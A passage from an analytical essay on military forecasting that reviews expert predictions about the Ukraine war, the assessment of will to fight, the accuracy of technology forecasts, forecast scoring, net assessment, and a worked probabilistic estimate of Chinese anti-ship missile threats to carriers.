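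The two sides also disagree about what the forecasts were. Renz says that none of the specialists she covers confidently predicted victory within days or weeks. Cohen and O'Brien describe a broad consensus that Russia would win quickly. Both accounts quote Michael Kofman, an American specialist on the Russian military. Cohen and O'Brien quote him writing in January 2022 that Russia could do "almost anything" militarily in Ukraine. Renz quotes his warning that it is hard to predict how an operation will end after its first move. In CNAS's *Russia's Shock and Awe* (2022), Kofman and Jeffrey Edmonds correctly warned on 21 February that a major attack seemed imminent. They also expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine's air defences quickly.

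Cohen and O'Brien have better evidence of what the public and officials heard, while Renz has better evidence of what specialists knew. But listing Russia's weaknesses is different from forecasting its defeat, and several of the most confident statements are hard to reconcile with Renz's account. Neither side is neutral. Renz is defending her own field, and The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024) notes that critics accuse Cohen and O'Brien of wanting to discredit opponents of full support for Ukraine. Both sides also chose their quotations after they knew the result.

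### Will to fight, corruption and false reports

If a third of an army will not fight, its strength under Lanchester's square law is only 44 per cent of the figure calculated from its full headcount. An error that large matters more than most disagreements about tanks, but analysts seldom have a good way to detect it in peacetime.

An army's will to fight depends on the war. Dougherty cites the Finns, who fought the Soviet Union with great determination in 1939–40 and more cynically in the war that followed. Russian morale was good enough for Crimea and Syria, where the troops met little resistance or fought mainly from the air. Soldiers themselves may not know how they will behave under fire. Outsiders who guess tend to fall back on national stereotypes, which is one reason analysts avoid the subject.

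Even close contact with an army may not be enough to judge whether it will fight. American trainers spent two decades with the Afghan army, and the US government still did not expect it to collapse as fast as it did in August 2021. Six months later Berrier doubted the Ukrainians' will to fight, and he told Congress in March 2022 that this had been a bad assessment. He may have been correcting for the mistake about Afghanistan. But Ukraine had given evidence of its will to fight that Afghanistan had not. After a bloody defeat in 2014, Ukrainian volunteers formed about 50 battalions, and the army then held its line for seven years.

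Leadership is hard to judge because exercises rarely force a general to abandon a failing plan. Corruption is even harder to judge because the people involved hide it. Russian military prosecutors announced in 2019 that they had charged 2,800 military officials with corruption, over thefts worth about $90 million. That could mean corruption was widespread, that the authorities were finally dealing with it, or both. The figures also cover only the thefts prosecutors found and chose to pursue.

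Corruption and fear of superiors also lead officers to falsify reports, which American sailors call "gun-decking". Dougherty names it as one theme of a discussion among specialists about Russia's failures. If four levels of command each exaggerate the number of working vehicles by 5 per cent, the total that reaches the top is about 22 per cent too high. A foreign spy who steals the report gets a genuine document with a false number. An intercepted phone call or a minister's speech may repeat the number, so three apparently separate sources can share one error. According to Renz, Putin's intelligence officers had a similar incentive to please him, which may explain why he expected so little resistance.

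In 2018, the research organisation RAND published a model intended to make will to fight easier to assess. Analysts use it to rate an army on about thirty factors, from a soldier's own motives and a unit's cohesion to support from the state and society. RAND also added will to fight to a simulation of infantry combat and found that it changed the results.

The list is useful because it makes analysts ask the same questions about both sides. Anyone who had filled it in for Russia as well as Ukraine would have had to write something about Russian corruption and morale. But the ratings are opinions, and nobody knows how much each factor should count. Factors such as trust in officers and unit cohesion also overlap, so a mistake about one may recur in several ratings. The simulation shows that will to fight affects outcomes if simulated soldiers can lose heart, but not that analysts can measure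 it before a war. Testing that would require ratings of many armies, recorded before they fought.

For now, it seems safer to treat the defender's will to fight as unknown, like an enemy's skill, and to forecast the war twice, once assuming the defender collapses and once assuming it holds. The analyst can then look for evidence of which is more likely, such as desertions, volunteering and behaviour in earlier fighting.

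### Forecasts of military technology

Forecasting which weapons will exist seems easier than forecasting a war, because the enemy has less influence on the outcome. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) checked 81 predictions made in the 1990s about the year 2020. The predictions came from a magazine article, a think-tank report, an academic book, a US Army project and a novel by an Army intelligence officer.

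Ten senior Army scientists rated the statements in their own fields, and each statement received at least four ratings. A statement counted as true if, anywhere in the world, the technology was on sale, was in at least experimental use, or had passed tests as a complete system. The technology did not have to work in combat. The scientists could give partial credit between 0 and 1. When they disagreed, Kott and Perconti adopted the prevailing view, giving extra weight to those who knew the subject best.

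| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average score | 0.76 |
| Statements that scored at least 0.5 | 81% |
| Statements that pointed to a promising and active field of research | 89% |
| Average for sensors, cyber and electronic warfare, and command | 0.87 |
| Average for weapons, protection and vehicles | 0.65 |

Kott and Perconti's 2025 summary, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, puts accuracy at "76% or better", depending on the definition of a correct forecast. The share of correct forecasts falls from 81 to 73 per cent if a statement has to score more than 0.5 instead of at least 0.5. An earlier study by Fye and colleagues found that only 14 per cent of forecasts looking more than ten years ahead succeeded. They required the event to happen close to the predicted year (within six years either way for a 20-year forecast), while Kott and Perconti accepted any date up to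 2020.

Easy forecasts also score well under their rule. One of the 81 statements is a 1996 prediction that a cruise missile will be stealthy, but the US Air Force already had such a missile by then. A fairer test would compare the forecasters with someone who predicted that every working prototype of the 1990s would be available by 2020. Without that comparison, 0.76 could reflect either foresight or safe predictions.

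Selection probably raised the score too. Kott and Perconti left out statements too vague to judge, and whole publications that gave too little detail, so the result applies only to forecasters who were willing to be specific. They also did not count technologies that appeared but that nobody had predicted, which they acknowledge as a serious gap. A forecaster could therefore score 1.0 by making three safe predictions, even after missing every important technology.

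Other choices worked against the forecasters. Kott and Perconti turned "this may be possible if research succeeds" into "this will be available", and the scientists gave their ratings by 2018, two years before the deadline. It is hard to say which effect was larger. The two men were the chief scientist and the director of the Army Research Laboratory, which funds long-term research and benefits if people believe such forecasts work. The 89 per cent figure deserves the least weight, since a field may be active partly because research managers read the same forecasts and funded it.

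The gap in accuracy between forecasts for information technology and for physical weapons is more convincing. An earlier study of forecasts made in 1967 found a similar gap, with about 80 per cent correct for computers and communications and less than half for everything else. Computing power had been rising steadily for years, so forecasters could extend that trend, but they had no comparable trend for guns and armour.

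Even a correct forecast of this kind gives little information about war. Three of the five sources predicted swarms of armed drones that could destroy many ground targets. Someone who knew this in 1997 would still not have known how armies would defend against the drones, or which side in a given war would have more of them.

### Keeping a fair record

Cohen and O'Brien want outsiders to "keep book" on military analysts, so that analysts have to face their errors and think about the causes. To do that fairly, someone has to set questions in advance that have clear answers, such as "Will Russian troops control the government district of Kyiv on 10 March 2022?" The question "Will Russia defeat Ukraine?" is too vague. The National Interest notes that Russia failed to topple the government but still held 18 per cent of the country in October 2024, which could count as a yes or a no.

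A forecaster also has to state a forecast's conditions beforehand. Posen and Epstein assumed a frontal attack, and many forecasts for Ukraine assumed that Russia would follow its doctrine. A different plan makes such a forecast void only if the forecaster said in advance that it depended on the plan, because a condition mentioned only afterwards is an excuse.

Forecasters have to replace words such as "could" and "likely" with probabilities before their forecasts can be scored. An analyst who says that Kyiv could fall in 72 hours can't be shown to be wrong, whatever happens. A probability can be given a Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Kyiv didn't fall in 72 hours, so a forecast of 95 per cent would have scored 0.90, one of 60 per cent 0.36, and one of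 10 per cent 0.01.

The rule rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. Someone who believes that an event has a 70 per cent chance can expect an average score of 0.21 by saying so, but a worse 0.30 by claiming to be certain. Television and newspapers tend to reward exaggerated confidence instead. In January 2023 *Foreign Affairs* asked 73 experts whether Ukraine would eventually have to give up territory, and 44 put their confidence at seven out of ten or higher. The question had no deadline, so an expert who said yes could never be proved wrong.

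One result proves little, because an event with a 10 per cent chance sometimes happens. Analysts who were wrong about Kyiv can fairly say this only if they gave a probability at the time. Many forecasts together give stronger evidence. If a forecaster gives 90 per cent to each of 20 independent events and only 12 happen, the chance of 12 or fewer happening if those probabilities were right is about one in 2,400. The questions must come from different wars, since 20 forecasts about Ukraine could all fail because of one mistake about its army.

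Finally, the record has to include every forecast from a group of people chosen beforehand. Otherwise readers will remember Mearsheimer in 1991, or the retired American generals who were more hopeful about Ukraine in 2022, without knowing how often the same people were wrong. Including every forecast also lets readers compare experts with a simple rule. One such rule could be based on the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow's finding that countries that started wars after 1945 lost 80 per cent of them. Under that rule alone, Russia's chance of success would have been one in five, though the rule could not have been used to predict what would happen at Kyiv in particular.

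Governments can keep such a record even when the forecasts are secret. An intelligence agency could date and seal its analysts' probabilities, then have outsiders score them after the war. This would prevent the analysts from reinterpreting their forecasts afterwards.

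## Combining different kinds of evidence into one estimate

To record a probability before a war, an analyst has to combine evidence from tests, simulations, wargames and past wars, and can easily count the same evidence more than once. Suppose a range test puts a missile's kill probability at 0.72. Testers then use that figure to decide which vehicles count as destroyed in a mock battle, programmers enter it in a simulation, and wargame designers copy it from the simulation. All four results favour the missile, but only the range test measured its kill probability.

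Suppose also that the range-test result is four times as likely if the missile is good as if it is bad. An analyst who started at even odds should be 80 per cent confident that it is good. An analyst who instead treats the test, the simulation and the wargame as three independent pieces of evidence would reach odds of 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to one, and be over 98 per cent confident.

To avoid counting the same evidence twice, the analyst can trace each number back to where someone measured it and count it only once. Running a simulation adds no new evidence about its inputs, and a wargame mainly helps the analyst find decisions that the simulation should include. The analyst can use a past war to set the starting estimate or to check the final one, but not both.

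### Net assessment

In *Problems of Estimating Military Power* (1966), Andrew Marshall, an economist at RAND, called lists of troops and weapons an evasion of the problem. He argued that analysts can estimate a country's power only against a particular opponent in a particular situation. He also doubted that if A is stronger than B, and B is stronger than C, then A must be stronger than C.

One of the few attempts Marshall liked used maps of Asia. Analysts drew lines showing how far from home the United States and China could each supply a given number of units. The United States could match China rather far into the continent, even around India's northern borders, contrary to a common view. Marshall also complained that most calculations assumed both sides would handle their forces equally well, although real wars are full of errors and bad doctrine. Thirty years later, Biddle's simulated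 Iraqis were also unrealistically competent.

Marshall directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment from 1973 to 2015. The word "net" means that analysts study both sides together. *Net Assessment* (Bracken 2006) gives an example of what can happen when they don't. In the 1950s, RAND analysts overestimated the Soviet bomber threat because they did not know that the bombers' engines were unreliable and that few of the planes could reach the United States. A handful of intelligence officials knew, but secrecy rules kept them from telling anyone, so a better model would not have corrected RAND's estimate.

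Skypek's *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment* (2010) divides the evaluation of a military balance into four parts. Analysts follow long-term trends in weapons and spending, study how each side intends to fight, and look for where one side has an advantage. They then use scenarios, often played as wargames, to explore how the balance might change over 20 to 25 years. They aim to diagnose the competition and leave policy to others. Following trends over decades can reveal changes that look small from year to year. Bracken notes that China had almost no missiles facing Taiwan in the mid-1980s and more than 800 two decades later.

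Net assessment is good at finding neglected questions, but its record is hard to judge. CNAS (2025) credits the office, which had about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million, with anticipating China's military challenge by decades. But many of its assessments are still secret, and an office that explores many possible futures will be right about some of them. The National Interest's *Don't Worship at the Altar of Andrew Marshall* criticizes Marshall for consistently hedging, and quotes his admission in 1999 that analysts had no adequate models of information warfare. Net assessment also has no rule for turning a diagnosis into a probability, so skilled assessors who disagree have no agreed way to settle the matter.

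Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of Net Assessment closed in March 2025. The encyclopedia article *Office of Net Assessment* cites an October 2025 Washington Post report that he had restored it with a lower status.

### Campaign analysis

Campaign analysis starts from a narrower question and ends with a calculation. Scholars had used it for decades without an agreed definition when Tecott and Halterman (2021), in *The Case for Campaign Analysis*, set out six steps. Applied to a missile attack on an aircraft carrier, they might look like this:

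1. **Select a question.** Could China put one American carrier out of action on the first day of a war?
2. **Develop a scenario.** The analyst fixes the carrier's distance from China, the warning each side has and the number of missiles.
3. **Construct a model.** This could be a chain of probabilities combined with a salvo equation.
4. **Assign values.** Each input gets a range as well as a best guess.
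5. **Analyse sensitivity.** The analyst varies the inputs to see which ones change the answer.
6. **Interpret and present the results.** Readers see the assumptions together with the answer.

This method's main strength is that a critic can change one value and repeat the calculation. *BEAM* (Gallagher, Comar and Sturgeon, 2024) presents a simulation for this kind of work, which the United States gives to other NATO countries for free.

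Bracken distrusts complex models because their builders rarely discuss how uncertain the relationships between the variables are. In *Models, Data, and War* (1975), Stockfisch had already criticised the data and models behind studies of conventional forces. The fifth step partly addresses these criticisms, but an analyst can vary only what is in the model. An analyst who assumed in 2022 that Russia would follow its doctrine could have tried every plausible value for its tanks and artillery without the model producing the attack that Russia actually made. It therefore makes sense to use net assessment to decide what belongs in the model and campaign analysis to calculate what follows.

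### How much a test should count

The fourth step is hardest when nearly all the data come from tests. Bayesian statistics offers a way to use them without treating them as combat. The analyst starts with a prior, which is a belief about the success rate before seeing the data, and revises it as results arrive. With a uniform prior, every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. After s successes and f failures, the average estimate is

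(s + 1)/(s + f + 2).

Suppose a missile succeeds in all 11 of its tests. If each test counts as much as a combat shot, the estimated combat success rate is 12/13, or 0.92. If each test counts as a fifth of a combat shot, the 11 successes count as 2.2 and the estimate is 3.2/4.2, or 0.76. The missile then succeeds in six of its first ten combat shots, which count in full. Each interval in the table has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true rate if the prior and the weight are right.

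| Weight of each test | Estimate after 11 tests | 90% interval | Estimate after 10 combat shots | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.78 to 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.63 to 0.91 |
| 1/5 | 0.76 | 0.39 to 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.43 to 0.84 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 to 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.35 to 0.80 |

The analyst could base the weight on how similar the tests were to one another. If r is the correlation between the results of any two tests, then n tests contain about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.4, 11 tests are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, so each gets a weight of one fifth. The analyst can't measure the correlation from 11 successes, because the results don't vary, and has to infer it from how much the targets, weather and crews differed.

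The analyst can also use the combat records of earlier weapons to decide how much to discount test results, but has to choose which weapons are similar enough. The discount would be severe if based on the Sparrow missile's record in Vietnam, but mild if based on a bomb that was about as accurate in combat as in tests.

Combat results can correct a bad choice of weight, but slowly. At full weight, the analyst would have given exactly six successes in ten combat shots a probability of about 2 per cent. The probability would have been 9.5 per cent at a weight of a fifth and 9.1 per cent at zero. The ten shots are therefore evidence against full weight, but they can hardly distinguish a fifth from zero.

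An analyst who thinks the tests were easier than combat should lower the test success rate as well as the tests' weight, because a lower weight alone does not correct for the difference. Suppose the missile had succeeded in 950 of 1,000 tests. Even at a fifth of their weight, these would count as 200 shots, and six successes in ten combat shots would lower the estimate only from 0.95 to 0.93.

### China's anti-ship ballistic missiles

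China has built ballistic missiles to hit ships at sea, but has never fired one at an enemy carrier. According to *China's DF-27 Conventional ICBM & ASBM* (Erickson, 2025), the Pentagon's 2025 report implies that four families of China's land-based missiles now include an anti-ship version. The DF-21D can reach about 1,500 to 1,800 kilometres. The Washington Times (2026) reports that American intelligence puts the range of intermediate missiles, which include the DF-26, at 3,000 to 5,500 kilometres. The Pentagon puts the DF-27's range at 5,000 to 8,000 kilometres. *China's YJ-20 hypersonic missile tilting Pacific's naval balance* (Sasmita, 2026) reports that Chinese state television showed a warship launching another type, the YJ-20, in July.

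The closest available combat record is a poor match. In 2024 Yemen's Houthis hit merchant ships with simpler anti-ship ballistic missiles but did not hit the American warships they fired at.

Most of the public evidence concerns the missile's last few minutes. Moiseev's *Chinese Missiles Hit Full-Scale Copies of a US Destroyer and Aircraft Carrier* (2026) describes satellite photographs of large holes in two mock-ups in the Taklamakan desert after a strike by an unknown weapon in late June. In November, Sputnik Afghanistan's *Carrier Killer in Action* (2026), from Russian state media, reported television footage of a DF-26B hitting a full-size mock-up of a carrier in the desert of Xinjiang, the same region. The footage and the photographs may show the same trial, so an analyst should not count them as two successes. The mock-ups were also stationary, and the testers knew their location.

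China fired a DF-26B and a DF-21D into the South China Sea in August 2020. Erickson (2020) wrote in *The China Anti-Ship Ballistic Missile (ASBM) Bookshelf* that Chinese sources had since confirmed that the missiles struck a moving target. If the sources are right, this is much better evidence than craters in a desert. But a report in the same work places the landing area inside a zone that the authorities had closed for exercises, so the crews probably knew roughly where the target would be.

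| Link | Public evidence | Main unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Find the carrier | China has satellites, long-range radars and drones | How many would survive in a war |
| Track it and pass its position to the launcher | Very little | The delay, especially under jamming |
| Launch and reach the right area | Several launches | How many launches failed |
| Pick out the carrier and steer towards it | Hits on mock-ups, and Chinese reports of a hit on a moving target | The effect of decoys and jamming |
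| Get past the fleet's interceptors | No published trial | How well the interceptors work against a manoeuvring warhead |
| Disable the carrier | Holes in mock-up decks | Whether the crew could repair the damage and resume flying |

The second link is probably the least known. A carrier moving at 30 knots covers about 11 kilometres in 12 minutes. If a missile takes that long to arrive, the ship could be anywhere in a circle of about 390 square kilometres. If the position data was already 20 minutes old at launch, the circle grows to about 2,800 square kilometres. Longer range also makes the search harder, because the area within 8,000 kilometres of a launcher is about 20 times as large as the area within 1,800.

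Analysts disagree mostly about these early links. According to The National Interest's *DF-26B*, Erickson thinks China's reconnaissance and targeting are good enough to use the missile against ships, although he accepts that the United States and its allies have many countermeasures. National Security Journal lists interceptors, jamming, decoys and dispersal among them. Overt Defense's *Chinese Anti-Ship Ballistic Missiles* (2019) is more sceptical, and argues that the largest problem is getting the missile to a place where it can find the ship.

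Chinese sources are divided as well. Janes reports that experts quoted in the state-owned Global Times said an exercise had demonstrated the DF-26's capability, in response to Western analysts who had seen no evidence of a test against a moving target at sea. Yet *PLA scientists propose a plan to destroy US carrier groups from 3,000km away* (Chen, 2026) describes a proposal by Chinese military researchers for attacking American forces that are now protected by distance. The DF-26 can already fly 3,000km, which suggests that range is not their only problem. State media have a reason to make the missile look ready, while researchers seeking support for a new plan have a reason to stress what is missing. American specialists may lean towards caution because underrating the missile could lead to the loss of a carrier.

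No reliable public figure exists for the chance of a hit, so these ranges are assumptions chosen to show how the uncertainties combine. Suppose the chance that China finds the carrier and passes on a good position in time is between 20 and 90 per cent. If it does, suppose each missile has between a 5 and a 50 per cent chance of working, picking out the ship, getting past the defences and hitting. If eight missiles rely on the same position but otherwise succeed or fail independently, the overall chance of at least one hit is between 7 and 90 per cent.

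If every value in both ranges is equally likely, the average chance of a hit is about 46 per cent. With the chance per missile fixed at 0.2, varying the first input across its range changes the chance of a hit from 17 to 75 per cent. A hit might stop flight operations for only a few hours, so the chance of disabling the carrier is lower than the chance of hitting it.

### Stating the estimate

A useful statement of this result would read:

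If China fires eight anti-ship ballistic missiles at one carrier that is within range, manoeuvring and using decoys, the chance of at least one hit is between 7 and 90 per cent, with an average of 46. The estimate depends most on whether China can keep track of the ship. A successful sea trial against a moving target with decoys and jamming should raise the estimate, while repeated failures to follow carriers in peacetime should lower it.

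The range covers different assumptions about the inputs. Unlike the intervals for the invented missile, it has no stated chance of containing the true value, and readers should know this. The analyst should also decide in advance how much each observation would change the estimate.

A planner given such a wide range can make a mistake by acting on a best guess as though it were certain. Suppose a government can keep its carriers close to China, keep them far away, or use a mixed plan in which some aircraft fly from dispersed bases and the carriers approach only if the missiles prove ineffective. In invented units, the close plan leads to a harm of 10 if the missiles fail and 100 if they work. The figures for the distant plan are 40 and 45, because the carriers contribute little in either case. The figures for the mixed plan are 20 and 60.

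| Plan | Average loss if the chance that the missiles work is 7% | 46% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers close | 16 | 51 | 91 |
| Carriers far away | 40 | 42 | 45 |
| Mixed | 23 | 38 | 56 |

The most likely outcome, at 46 per cent, is that the missiles fail. A planner who treated that outcome as certain would send the carriers close and lose 51 units on average, compared with 38 under the mixed plan. The close plan does better than the mixed plan if the missiles fail, and the distant plan does better if they work. But the mixed plan avoids the worst result of each, and it has the lowest average loss whenever the chance that the missiles work is between 20 and 57 per cent.

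Those two limits also help the planner decide which evidence to pay for. A trial that could lower the estimate only from 46 to 35 per cent would not change the plan, no matter how much the engineers learned from it. A cheaper exercise that showed whether a carrier can escape tracking for a day might change it.
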